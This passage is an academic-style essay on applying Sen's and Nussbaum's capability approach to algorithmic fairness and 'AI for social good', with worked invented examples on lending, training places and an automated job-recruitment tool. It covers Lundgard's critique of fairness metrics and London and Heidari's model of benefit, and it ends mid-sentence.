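# The capability approach in algorithmic fairness and participatory AI for social good

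## Capabilities and statistical fairness: the basic ideas

The capability approach is a framework in ethics and development economics for judging how well people are doing, and how well institutions serve them, by what people can actually do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a partial theory of justice on it. Its best-known offshoot is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which scores countries on longevity and schooling as well as income.

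Algorithmic fairness is a younger field, mostly within computer science, in which researchers study whether automated decisions about loans, jobs or welfare treat people justly. Their standard tests compare rates between groups, such as the share of each group that gets a loan or how often the software is wrong about each group. Since 2010 a few philosophers and computer scientists have proposed judging AI systems by how they affect people's capabilities, and some want the people affected to help decide which capabilities count.

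### The bicycle

The stock example in the literature is a bicycle. Like money, information and access to an AI tool, a bicycle is a resource, a means to something else. People want one because it gets them places. Whether it does so depends on conversion factors, the conditions that determine how far a particular person can turn a resource into something she does or is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives examples of three kinds. Someone who learned to ride as a child gets a lot of mobility out of a bicycle, while someone with a physical impairment gets little or none (a personal factor). Local custom may forbid women to cycle (a social factor), or there may be no decent road (an environmental factor).

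Under the right conditions, a bicycle owner has a capability, which is a real opportunity to do or be something she has reason to value, in this case to get around. If she rides to work, riding is a functioning, something she actually does. She may also be able to walk or take the bus, and may choose the bus instead. Her capability set consists of all the combinations of functionings open to her, and she chooses from it.

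A capability is a real opportunity, which a legal right alone does not guarantee. A citizen may have the legal right to vote but lack the capability because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no way to get there. It also matters which opportunities a person can combine. A poor single parent in a country without social provision can hold a job or look after her children properly, but not both. An evaluator who assessed each opportunity separately would therefore overestimate her capabilities.

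Choice distinguishes a capability from a functioning. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, compares Gandhi, fasting in protest against British rule, with the victim of a famine. Both are undernourished, so their functioning is the same, but Gandhi could have eaten. The same distinction applies to people who do not use an AI service. Some have turned it down and others never had a usable way to access it, but a count of users does not separate the two groups.

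Sen at first used "capability" in the singular for the whole set of functionings open to a person, as Robeyns explains in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*. Nussbaum and most later writers speak of many capabilities, one for each functioning. Robeyns adds that opportunities come in degrees. For example, an equally talented man and woman may both have a chance of professional success, but the woman's chance may be much lower. In all these usages a capability belongs to a person, unlike the "capabilities" of a model, by which computer scientists mean what the software can do.

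### Why Sen rejected income and utility

Sen argues that income is a poor measure of advantage because people differ in what they can do with the same amount and in what they need it for. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen (1983) borrows Adam Smith's example of eighteenth-century England, where even the poorest respectable person would have been ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. People in most places value being able to appear in public without shame, but the goods this requires, and therefore the income, depend on what everyone else is wearing.

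Sen spends longer rejecting utility, meaning pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. Suppose that two people share a fixed income, and that one of them, who is disabled, gets half as much utility from any sum as the other does. A utilitarian wants the largest total utility, and so must give more money to the person who gets more utility from it. If utility grows with the square root of income, for instance, the total is largest when the disabled person gets 20 per cent of the money and the other person gets 80 per cent. The disabled person then has less money and also gets less utility from each pound.

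Equalising total utility instead of maximising the sum would send more money to the disabled person, but only while he is unhappy. Sen supposes that the man is as contented as anybody, because he has a jolly disposition, low aspirations, or a religious faith that promises him a reward after death. He then has no shortfall of utility to make good, but he still cannot move about. If we think he still has a claim to help, the claim must rest on something other than his state of mind. Sen suggests that it rests on "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, feed and clothe oneself, and take part in the life of the community.

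People who live with deprivation for long enough tend to come to terms with it and ask for less than they would in better circumstances. Preferences shaped in this way are called adaptive preferences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* quotes Sen on the overworked domestic servant and the landless labourer, whose hardships hardly register in any measure of happiness because both have had to accept their situation. Adaptive preferences are a strong argument against using utility to measure well-being, but they also make it harder to find out what people need from an AI system by asking them.

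Sen thinks that capabilities are not all that matters, because they tell us too little about whether a process is fair. Given equal care, women tend to live longer than men, so a person who cared only about an equal capability for long life could argue for giving men more medical attention. Sen thinks this would plainly be unfair. His example is a problem for anyone who wants to replace tests of equal treatment with capability tests.

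### Sen and Nussbaum on lists

Comparing capabilities requires deciding which ones to compare. A principle of distribution consists of a measure, which is what should be distributed, and a rule for how to distribute it. "Equal incomes for all" has income as its measure and equality as its rule. Sen argues for capability as the measure but doesn't name a definitive set of capabilities, and he mostly leaves the rule open. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) specifies both the set of capabilities and the rule.

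Her measure is a list of ten central capabilities:

1. Life, meaning a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health, including nourishment and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: free movement, safety from assault, choice in matters of reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought, informed by an adequate education.
5. Emotions, including attachments to other people.
6. Practical reason, or being able to form and reflect on one's own plan of life.
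7. Affiliation: living with others, and having their respect as an equal.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment, both political (taking part in political choices) and material (holding property, seeking work on equal terms).

Nussbaum argues that a just society guarantees every citizen at least a minimum level of each of the ten central capabilities, and that a government wrongs its citizens if it neglects one to promote the others. The government must guarantee the opportunity to exercise each capability, but should not force people to exercise it. For example, the American Amish support the right to vote but believe it is wrong for them to vote, so compulsory voting would violate their beliefs. Nussbaum keeps the items on her list general so that each country can work out the details, and she expects to revise the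 list.

Sen objects to "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities, chosen by theorists" without public discussion. He accepts lists made for a particular purpose, and has named many capabilities himself, such as being well nourished or able to move around. But he does not see how anyone could choose the items and their weights without knowing what the list is for. He also argues that a list settled in advance by theorists would leave citizens with nothing to decide.

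Nussbaum finds Sen's general support for freedom too vague to be useful. A firm's freedom to pollute limits everyone else's freedom to enjoy clean air, and an employer's freedom to discriminate is unjust by definition. Supporting more freedom in general does not settle which of these freedoms should give way. She also uses Sen's point about adaptive preferences against him, arguing that if every nation writes its own list of capabilities, one that sees no need to educate girls will leave their education out.

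Critics have also challenged Nussbaum's list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the political philosopher Susan Okin suspected years of cross-cultural discussion should have changed it more than they did. Still, the gap in Sen's approach seems more serious in practice. He wants people to choose the relevant capabilities through public reasoning but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, has never explained in detail how a group should do this. The people running an AI project need a way to do it, because they have to choose particular capabilities before they can evaluate anything.

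### Three statistical measures on one table

Anyone can compute the usual statistical fairness measures from a table of decisions and outcomes, without any of this philosophy. In an invented example, a lender's software decides on 200 applications, 100 from each of two groups. Half of group A and a fifth of group B would repay a loan. These shares are the groups' base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
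|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 4 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 16 |
| Would default, refused | 40 | 64 |
| **All approved** | **50 of 100** | **32 of 100** |

*Statistical parity* means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. It does not hold here, because the software approves 50 per cent of group A and 32 per cent of group B.

*Equal error rates* means that the software makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. It does so here, refusing 20 per cent of the people in each group who would have repaid (10 of 50, and 4 of 20) and approving 20 per cent of those who will default (10 of 50, and 16 of 80).

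*Calibration* requires a prediction to mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Strictly, it applies to scores, so among people to whom the software gives a 70 per cent chance of repaying, about 70 per cent should repay in each group. For a yes-or-no answer, the nearest equivalent is that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups, and so do refused applicants. The software fails this test too, because 80 per cent of approved applicants repay in group A (40 of 50) but only 50 per cent in group B (16 of 32).

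When base rates differ, the three criteria generally cannot all hold, because the same error rates, applied to a different mix of repayers and defaulters, produce different approval rates and different repayment rates among those approved. If the lender also approves 50 people from group B, it achieves statistical parity. But only 20 people in that group would repay, so at most 40 per cent of those approved would do so, against 80 per cent in group A. The lender would also approve at least 30 of group B's 80 defaulters, nearly twice the error rate for group A. Better prediction would not remove the conflict, because flawless software would approve 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, which violates statistical parity.

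So someone has to choose between the measures without any guidance from the arithmetic. The table also doesn't show what a loan did for anyone who got one.

### What "AI for social good" leaves undefined

Many AI projects have aims that are harder to put in such a table. "AI for social good" refers to research and projects that present AI as serving public benefit, for example in health, conservation or welfare. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), who have worked on such projects, complain in *Envisioning Communities* that researchers have seldom defined this good and have never agreed on a definition.

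Bondi and colleagues summarise earlier criticisms of the term "AI for social good". Ben Green argues that the label is meaningless because it can cover both police reform and predictive policing (software that forecasts crime to direct police). He also thinks it steers researchers towards small technical improvements to existing institutions when larger reforms might do more. Jared Moore worries that the word "good" distracts people from the harm a technology may do, and would rename the field AI for "not bad".

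In one attempt at a definition, Luciano Floridi and colleagues count a system as AI for social good if it prevents, mitigates or resolves problems that harm human life or the natural world, *or* if it enables "socially preferable" or environmentally sustainable developments. Either condition is enough, so the definition is broad. A police department could say in good faith that predictive policing mitigates a problem that harms human life, and Green's objection would still apply. Contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic raise the same difficulty without bad faith on either side, since they promised a large gain in public health but posed a serious risk to privacy. Whether such an app counts as good depends on which liberties people value most and which they would give up.

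### The proposals from 2010 to 2026

The capability approach offers one way to fill the gap, but little work has applied it to AI. Mark Coeckelbergh made an early proposal in 2010 for applying it to health care in which AI assistance replaces human carers. Bondi and colleagues note that he used Nussbaum's list of capabilities and did not ask patients for their own. In 2020, Alan Lundgard applied the approach to the question of how to measure justice in machine learning.

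Bondi and colleagues published PACT, the Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies, in 2021. At the time, they could point to only two papers as models of work grounded in the capability approach: one by Thinyane and Bhat on a mobile app for identifying victims of human trafficking in Thai fisheries, and one by Kumar and colleagues on women's health in India. Alex John London and Hoda Heidari added an account of benefit and assistance in 2023, and Emanuele Ratti and Mark Graves added a capability approach to AI ethics in 2025. The CARE framework followed in 2026.

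These works appeared at several venues, including the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). PACT appeared at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

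## Choosing what to compare: decision rates or real opportunities

The standard fairness tests compare rates between groups. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, argues that rates are the wrong thing to compare. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether to measure justice by people's resources or by their capabilities. Lundgard thinks fairness researchers have sided with resources, often without noticing that they had a choice.

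### Lundgard's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A principle of distribution has a measure and a rule, but a "fairness metric" merges the two.
2. The measures used in fair machine learning resemble resources. They can be single numbers, and they are means to something else.
3. Anyone can check a single number, but a measure of means misses differences in what people can do with them.
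4. The capability theorists' objections to resources therefore apply to these measures too.
5. A measure of capabilities avoids the objections, and may still be open enough to public checking.

"Equal predictive accuracy" is a typical fairness metric that combines a measure, accuracy, with a rule, equality. A researcher who doesn't separate the two may try several rules, such as equal accuracy for all groups or the best possible accuracy for the worst-off group, without asking whether accuracy is the right thing to distribute. The word "metric" adds to the confusion because philosophers often use it for the measure alone, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does.

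Lundgard's main example of a resource theory is the one that the American philosopher John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls measures how well off people are by their "primary goods", which include rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. His difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off people as much as possible. Lundgard, following Nussbaum, argues that Rawls still uses a single number, because applying the difference principle requires knowing who is worst off, and Rawls relies on income and wealth to rank people.

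Lundgard claims only a resemblance, and admits it is unclear whether anyone can possess or use a model's accuracy the way they can money. But fairness researchers write about "allocating" accuracy across groups, and their measures cover far less than Rawls's primary goods. If the objections to primary goods have any force, they should apply even more strongly to these narrower measures.

A measure has *publicity* if people can understand it and verify it for themselves, and *sensitivity* if it reflects the differences between people and their circumstances that affect how well off they are. Income has high publicity but, for the reasons Sen gave, low sensitivity. Rawls's theory starts from citizens whose physical needs and mental capacities fall within the normal range. Lowry (2018) objects in *Sen's Capability Critique* that a theory must be able to represent an inequality before anyone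 can use it to decide whether that inequality is unfair.

Lundgard compares four kinds of measure:

| | Can be a single number? | A means to something else? | Sensitive? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual measures in machine learning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capabilities | No | No | Yes | Yes? |
| Welfare or utility | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The question mark is his. He puts "No" in the first column for capabilities because, following Nussbaum, he thinks they are several different goods that no single scale can measure.

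Lundgard raises two objections to keeping resources as the measure and giving disabled people more of them. The extra money may not remove the obstacle, for instance if an employer refuses to adapt a workplace and calls the request unreasonable. It may also be demeaning, because it treats a disability as a loss for which other people owe compensation. Neither objection shows that extra resources are useless, and capability theorists also redistribute resources, since nobody can hand out capabilities directly. But an evaluator who counts only resources won't know whether they improved people's capabilities.

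### Application tests for blind jobseekers

Lundgard's first case concerns job sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed, where software searches CVs for promising candidates and sends them timed skills tests. He imagines a site that tries to correct for past discrimination by sending fewer tests to candidates from dominant groups and more to candidates from legally protected groups. Disabled candidates are then doing well if we count the tests they receive.

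Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads a web page aloud or converts it to braille. According to Lundgard, designers of application tests typically don't make them work with screen readers. A blind candidate may therefore receive the same test as an equally qualified sighted candidate but be unable to complete it. Sending her more tests will not help. Even if her screen reader can open the test, a time limit may put her at a disadvantage, because navigating a web page can take longer with a screen reader (although some blind people read text much faster this way than sighted people do). In 2018, 19 per cent of disabled adults in the United States had a job, compared with 66 per cent of other adults, so a site can't assume that inviting disabled people to apply gives them a real opportunity.

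Lundgard calls this a real-world case study, which overstates it. The job sites and the tests exist, but the fair allocation of tests is hypothetical, and he reports no data on blind candidates who received them.

A statistician could also say that the site counted the wrong event. Comparing the shares of blind and sighted candidates who finished the test, or who had a job a month later, would reveal the gap without the concept of capabilities. I think this reply is largely right, and it limits what the case can prove.

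To work out a completion rate for blind candidates, the site has to know who is blind, and a candidate who expects discrimination has good reason not to say. Nobody could tell from a low completion rate alone what had gone wrong, either. Somebody would have to watch candidates attempt the test or ask them about it.

### Predictive text in two dialects

The second case comes from *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018). Engineers usually train a model to make its average error as small as possible. A small group contributes little to that average, so the model may serve it badly. Some of the group's members then stop using the product, the next version learns from even less of their data, and predictions get even worse for those who remain. In one of the paper's simulations, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy,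 but after 500 rounds of retraining almost nobody from one group was left.

Their remedy is to minimise the average error of whichever group has the highest. But the developers of an online service often don't know who belongs to which group, or even what the groups are. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore ignore every example whose error falls below a threshold, and weight each of the others by the square of the amount by which its error exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 1, an error of 3 counts four times as much as an error of 2. A group that the model serves badly will have many large errors, so training concentrates on it without anyone having to identify it.

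Hashimoto and colleagues present this as a version of Rawls's difference principle, with accuracy as "a resource to be allocated". It does not require equal accuracy, which a developer could achieve by making predictions worse for the majority without helping the worst-off group.

They tested the method on predictive text, using tweets in African-American English and in standard American English. They trained ten simple language models, five the usual way and five with their method, varying the share of African-American English in the training data from 10 to 90 per cent. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, then retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with the help of one of the models, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. From 1,000 sets of answers, the researchers simulated how user numbers would change over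 time. Median satisfaction in the minority group rose from 3.7 under ordinary training to 4.0 under the new method, and the share of users who would stay rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for standard English.

Lundgard points out that nobody asked the workers whether they spoke African-American English. The experiment measured the experience of copying out tweets in the dialect, which may be different from having a phone predict your own speech. Speakers might welcome better predictions, since phones often mark their words as misspelled. But some use the dialect partly to set themselves apart from the mainstream, and they might be insulted if a phone imitated them. Lundgard has no evidence either way and says the question is open.

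He gives a better example in a footnote. Face recognition is often less accurate for minorities, and a developer can narrow the gap with more varied training images. If the police then use the software to watch those minorities more closely, the improved accuracy may leave them worse off.

Hashimoto and colleagues were less attached to accuracy than Lundgard's account suggests. They asked about satisfaction and continued use to learn what the predictions were worth to people. Workers' comments also suggested to them that people cared more about getting slang completed than common words, so the error they had trained the model to reduce did not quite match what users wanted. This supports Lundgard's claim that accuracy is only a means, and shows that fairness researchers learned the same thing by asking people.

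Lundgard doesn't blame Rawls for any of this. Rawls puts equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity ahead of the difference principle, and he meant his principles for a whole society rather than a single product such as a messaging app. The case is evidence against using accuracy as a measure of justice, but it does little to show that capabilities are better than primary goods.

### Two hundred training places

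Whether two groups appear to be treated equally can depend on the measure. In an invented example, groups A and B, each with 500 people, apply for 200 places on a training course. The organisers select 100 people from each group, so both have a selection rate of 20 per cent and statistical parity holds. Of those selected, 80 people from group A can get to the course, but only 40 from group B can, because few buses run where group B lives. So 16 per cent of group A and 8 per cent of group B have a real opportunity to attend.

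The organisers could move places from group A to group B, or pay for transport that raises group B's figure to 80 per cent.

| | Selected (A, B) | Able to attend (A, B) | Real access (A, B) | Total able to attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection | 100, 100 | 80, 40 | 16%, 8% | 120 |
| Places moved to group B | 67, 133 | 53, 53 | 10.7%, 10.7% | 107 |
| Equal selection plus transport | 100, 100 | 80, 80 | 16%, 16% | 160 |

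Moving places equalises access but lowers total attendance, because each moved place goes from someone with an 80 per cent chance of being able to use it to someone with a 40 per cent chance. Group A loses about 27 attendees and group B gains about 13. Whether this is an improvement depends on the rule used to judge it. Someone who wants the most people trained will leave the places where they were, while someone who wants to help the worse-off group as much as possible will move them, as will anyone who thinks an extra attendee from group B is worth more than two from group A. Providing transport is better than either option by all of these rules, if the organisers can afford it.

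Suppose instead that the organisers keep a waiting list for each group and refill every place that someone can't take up. If the people they select are typical of their group, they can fill all 200 places with 100 people from each group, so the two groups attend at equal rates. But 300 people in group B could never have taken a place, compared with 100 in group A. Equal attendance rates can therefore hide a large inequality in opportunity, even though attendance is much closer than selection to what people care about.

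### The case for resources

Rawls's defenders would say that they can already handle much of this. In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, the political philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that a careful resource theorist can allow for most of Sen's reasons why people get different benefits from the same income. Someone who earns $910 a month selling fast food in Alaska is worse off than someone who earns $900 for the same work in San Diego, because she has to pay more for heating and warm clothes. Pogge's solution is to subtract what people ordinarily need to spend to enjoy a resource. On this view, a training place is worth less to people who have to pay for a taxi, so the organisers can record group B's disadvantage without mentioning capabilities.

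For Pogge, the real disagreement is about people whose bodies or minds make them less able to use a resource. Capability theorists consider how well each individual can convert resources into opportunities, whereas resource theorists value a person's share by ordinary human needs. Lundgard's blind jobseeker is therefore a much harder case for Pogge than the missing buses.

Pogge could treat the test as covert discrimination. He argues that a resource theorist should object to job requirements, such as a minimum height, that exclude many women without mentioning sex and have little to do with the work. Requiring sight in a test for a job that doesn't need it looks similar. But he detects such bias by comparing the requirement with an unbiased account of ordinary human needs and abilities, and most people would include sight in that account. Elizabeth Anderson has replied that the capability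 approach deals better with discrimination against disabled people, according to the summary of her essay in the Diversity Reading List, an online catalogue of philosophical writing, and in this case she seems to be right.

But Pogge has a good point about how to describe the complaint. He thinks that women suffer mostly because institutions treat them unequally, and that asking for compensation for special needs weakens their case, since men could then make claims based on their larger bodies or shorter lives. Similarly, the blind jobseeker is asking the employer to stop using a test that shuts her out, not asking for compensation for being blind.

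He also thinks that the debate should be decided by which approach can supply the better *public* criterion of justice. Capabilities look weakest on this test. The organisers of the training course can check their own list to see whom they have selected, but to find out who can attend, they need to know about each person's transport, health and family. That information is expensive to collect, and people may prefer to keep it private.

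Lundgard reports two replies from capability theorists. One is that a society should accept a somewhat less exact standard if it does more for people's capabilities. The other is that a measure becomes public in a different way if the people it concerns choose it democratically, as in the five-step process he outlines. But a public vote on what to measure doesn't allow an outsider to check the measurements. And if two towns choose different capabilities, it will be hard to tell which runs the fairer course.

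The problem is less serious when an evaluator considers one capability at a time. Anyone with a screen reader can find out whether a test works with it and check the test against published web accessibility guidelines. This evidence is at least as public as an approval rate, and probably more so, since the company does not have to release its data. Assessments become harder to check publicly when the evaluator tries to combine many capabilities into a verdict on who is better off overall.

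Lundgard answers that machine learning is a rich industry and can afford the expense, though he concedes that small projects with little funding may have a better excuse. Many AI for social good projects are small and poorly funded, so his answer is least convincing for the projects that most often claim to benefit people.

### What decision rates are good for

Suppose the buses run equally well for both groups, and 80 per cent of the people selected from either can attend, but the organisers choose 100 people from group A and only 50 from group B. Real access is again 16 per cent for group A and 8 per cent for group B. A capability measure gives the same result as when the buses caused the gap, although this time the organisers may be discriminating. Comparing the selection rates, 20 per cent and 10 per cent, shows that the gap arises at selection.

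The best argument for keeping decision rates is that they describe what the decision-maker did, which is often what a court or regulator has to establish. In 1978, for example, American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence that an employer's procedure has an adverse impact. Employers know what they have to report, and rejected applicants can understand the result. A gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in relevant ways, but it gives an investigator a reason to demand an explanation. Discrimination can also occur when the rates are equal.

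Lundgard's comparison with resources fits these uses poorly. An auditor who compares how often a lender wrongly refuses people in two groups may be checking whether the lender takes equal care over both, without treating a low error rate as a good that the lender hands out. Sen concedes that people's capabilities aren't enough to determine whether a process is fair. An unequal error rate can be a sign of an unfair process even if nobody's capabilities change much.

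Decision rates also show which people do badly. Pogge discusses a condition, common in theories of justice, that we should judge a distribution by its pattern alone and ignore who has which share. A theorist who accepts this condition can't object when women hold most of the worst shares, as long as the pattern is the same, even though the condition sounds fair because it shouldn't matter whether a hardship falls on a man or a woman. This applies to capabilities as much as to money. An evaluator who reported only how many people fell below some minimum level of capability would miss it if nearly all of them were black.

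Rawls may be of limited help. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) reads his principle of fair equality of opportunity as his way of addressing fairness between groups. But Pogge notes that Rawls applies the principle only to the social class people grew up in, not to race or sex, perhaps because he assumed that inequalities of race and sex would disappear in a just society.

The method of Hashimoto and colleagues has the same limitation, because it protects the people with the largest errors without identifying them. The researchers say that these people may not be the groups that have historically suffered discrimination, and that the method is unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. For those decisions, someone has to record group membership and compare the rates.

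### Research that looks beyond the decision

When Lundgard wrote in 2020, some fairness researchers were already studying what happened to people after a decision. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, published by Lydia Liu and colleagues in 2018, shows that imposing a fairness constraint at one point in time does not ensure fairness later. This could happen with the lender in the earlier example, who could achieve statistical parity only by approving at least 30 people from group B who would default, up from 16. If a default makes it harder to borrow again, parity could damage the prospects of the group it was meant to help.

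*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also separates the measure from the rule. It compares the expected utility of a decision for each group, and treats the "pattern of justice" as a further choice. An egalitarian wants expected utility to be equal among people with comparable claims, while a sufficientarian wants every group to be above a threshold. In the training example, we could give a place the value 1 if the person can attend and 0 if she can't. Equal selection then yields 0.16 for group A and 0.08 for group B, which an egalitarian would reject. Moving places from group A to group B can equalize expected utility at 0.107. But if a sufficientarian sets the threshold at 0.15, only paying for transport brings both groups above it.

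So Lundgard's complaint that fairness metrics merge two questions no longer applies to the whole field, and a statistical test can include something like a capability. The 2025 work cites Sen on why people can't all turn the same resources into the same capabilities. But the calculation showed the inequality only because we already knew that 40 per cent of group B could attend. An analyst with only the selection data would probably have given every place the value 1 and found no inequality.

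Some of Sen's objections to utility also apply here. A single value for each outcome hides the difference between someone who turned down a place and someone who couldn't take it, unless the analyst deliberately preserves that difference. If she bases the values on reported satisfaction, adaptive preferences may distort them.

### Supplementing parity checks

Capability measures should therefore supplement parity checks rather than replace them, because the two detect different faults and the training course could have either or both. Adding capability measures is most worthwhile when people differ in what they can do with a favourable decision, as in the blind jobseeker's case. If everyone can use what they get, as with a cash payment into accounts they all have, an organisation will learn less from the extra work.

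*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly calls algorithmic fairness necessary but not sufficient for just AI. "Necessary" is too strong if it means that a system must pass every test, because the tests can conflict, as the paper acknowledges. It is more reasonable to require an organisation to run the tests and justify any failure. If the organisers move places to group B, the selection rates become 13 and 27 per cent. The organisers may have a good reason, but applicants from group A are entitled to hear it and to ask why they didn't pay for a bus instead.

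Passing the check also shouldn't protect a system from criticism if the system leaves people worse off. If the police use face recognition to harass a minority, making it equally accurate for everyone does not answer the objection to using it.

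## Stating what would count as a benefit

To argue that a system leaves someone worse off, an assessor needs an account of better and worse, preferably one she can write down before anyone builds the system. Most ethical guidance on AI doesn't supply one. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) cites a survey in which roughly half of the frameworks never mentioned benefit, and adds that the rest often described it only broadly. The paper offers a mathematical model, adapted from Sen's notation, that compares what a person can do and be before the system arrives with what they can do and be afterwards.

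### From resources to options

A hypothetical jobseeker cleans offices, has a bookkeeping certificate and has a son at primary school. A local agency places people in office jobs, and its recruiter interviews them in person. The agency plans to replace the recruiter with an automated tool that records video interviews at any hour and scores the answers. In the model, six letters represent the jobseeker's situation.

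| Symbol | Meaning | For the jobseeker |
|---|---|---|
| x | Her resources | Savings, a phone, knowing who is hiring |
| c | Her personal characteristics | Bookkeeping skills, good health |
| s | The social conditions she lives in | School hours, buses, what employers expect |
| f | A pattern of use, meaning one way of using what she has | Spending a morning at the agency |
| b | The functionings that result | Being in the running for an office job |
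| Q | Every b she can reach | All the lives open to her now |

The formula b = f(x; s, c) joins them up: one way of using her resources, given her conversion factors c and s, yields one set of functionings. She can choose x and f today but has to take c and s as they are, although over the years she might learn a language or campaign for better buses. Q is her capability set, and she would find its members by trying every pattern of use on every bundle of resources within her reach:

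Q = {b : b = f(x; s, c) for some f in F and some x in X}

F is the set of all patterns of use open to her, and X is the set of all bundles of resources she can obtain. An "interaction" is anything another person or an AI system does that changes X, c or s. A CV filter therefore interacts with applicants who have never heard of it, and the model covers them as well as the employer who bought it.

### A basic minimum and a life plan

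Having more options isn't always better. A smart speaker lets its owner play music without picking up a phone, which adds an option to Q, but for many people it changes nothing important. London and Heidari call this a weak benefit. To identify the benefits that matter, they judge each option against both a social minimum and the person's own goals.

To define the minimum, they score each option on a set of basic capabilities, such as Nussbaum's ten, and set a threshold for each. Q∗ contains the options in Q that clear every threshold. They call Q∗ the person's *real freedom* and think everybody is entitled to a non-empty one, because people need these capabilities to form, pursue and revise any plan of life. The thresholds are the same regardless of wealth or country, but they vary with c, since some people have disabilities so severe that they could never reach the usual level. This adjustment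 is realistic, but it could lower what a disabled person is owed if an assessor decides too quickly that she can't do something.

Above the minimum, people want different things. One person may want quiet days to write, while another works only to pay for fishing trips. A function v scores each option on each of a person's goals, according to her considered values rather than the passing preferences she acts on when tired or tempted. One option beats another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. The set M contains the options in Q that no other option in Q beats, which are the best lives she can reach, judged by her considered values.

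Sen's version of v produced a single number. London and Heidari keep the scores separate, because a single utility scale implies that a gain in one part of life can always make up for a loss in another, and that forcing a person to make that trade never wrongs her. Kantians reject this for some interests, which they think have no equivalent. Other people find that they can't combine their values into one number. Someone who can combine them can still use the model, with one goal instead of several. The drawback of separate scores is that many pairs of options have no ranking, so a developer can't tell a system to find the best option.

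Most people's best lives also meet the minimum, but M can contain options outside Q∗. For example, someone who loves her job may choose to work so much that she has no time for play. She falls short by choice, as Gandhi did when he fasted, and society has failed only workers who have no say over their hours.

### The conditions

London and Heidari state two conditions that an interaction must meet to be morally permissible, but they don't claim that meeting both is enough.

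- **The minimum condition.** If Q∗ contains at least one option before the interaction, it must contain at least one afterwards.
- **The life-plan condition.** For every option in M before the interaction, the person must have some option afterwards that is at least as good for every one of her goals.

They then give two conditions for *meaningful* benefit, either of which is sufficient.

- **Assistance with real freedom.** For every option in Q∗ before the interaction, some option in the new Q∗ is at least as good for every basic capability, and for at least one of the old options, some option in the new Q∗ is better.
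- **Assistance with a life plan.** For every option in M before the interaction, some option in the new Q is at least as good for every goal, and for at least one of the old options, some option in the new Q is better.

Their examples of help with real freedom include software that finds people in collapsed buildings after an earthquake. For help with a life plan, they suggest a generative model that builds web pages for a small business whose owner can't afford a developer.

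An assessor who has found a meaningful benefit must still check the necessary conditions. For example, a monitoring device could improve an old man's bodily health, and so assist his real freedom, but fail the life-plan condition because it ends the solitary walks he values most.

### The jobseeker before and after

Suppose the jobseeker has two goals, interesting work and time with her son, and rates her options out of ten for each. (The numbers are invented, and so are the options.)

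| Option | Work | Home | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Keep cleaning | 2 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| B. Compete for full-time bookkeeping posts in town | 7 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| C. Compete for bookkeeping posts in school hours, which the recruiter arranges with employers | 6 | 7 | Yes | No |
| D. Keep cleaning, with the recruiter's advice on what to study | 3 | 5 | Yes | No |
| E. Compete for full-time posts at bigger firms in the next town | 9 | 3 | No | Yes |
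| F. Keep cleaning, and practise interviews with the tool | 2 | 5 | No | Yes |

Q has four members before the change (A, B, C and D) and four afterwards (A, B, E and F). M contains B and C at first, since C beats both A and D, and contains A, E and F afterwards. So the number of her options stays the same, but the number of her best options rises from two to three, partly because C, which beat cleaning (A), is no longer available.

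The tool still fails the life-plan condition. E is at least as good as B for both goals, but no option on the new list gives her at least 6 for work and at least 7 for home. Losing D does not count against the tool in the same way, because D was never among her best options.

The minimum condition holds as long as cleaning lets her live decently. But suppose the cleaning fluids are damaging her lungs, and full-time work would leave her no time to care for her son. C may then have been the only option that met every threshold, and without it Q∗ is empty. London and Heidari regard that as a serious moral wrong.

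The agency can avoid both failures by keeping the recruiter available to anyone who asks. C and D then stay on the list, E beats B, and the tool counts as assistance with her life plan. An assessor could reach this conclusion before the agency signed a contract, but only if she had learned from jobseekers that school hours matter to them. She wouldn't need numerical scores, because the conditions depend only on whether one option is at least as good as another for a given goal, and most people can judge that about their own lives.

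### Five ways to go wrong

London and Heidari use the model to distinguish five wrongs that AI ethicists often group together as bias or unfairness. In each, one person gets another to live by somebody else's goals.

*Unjustified paternalism* means restricting people for their own good without sufficient justification. London and Heidari begin with an example of justified interference. A man absorbed in conversation boards a downtown train when he wants to go uptown, and his friend drags him off. She knows where he wants to go, he doesn't know he is on the wrong train, she has no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm harms him less than the mistake would. Interference with a competent adult is unjustified if any of these four conditions is not met.

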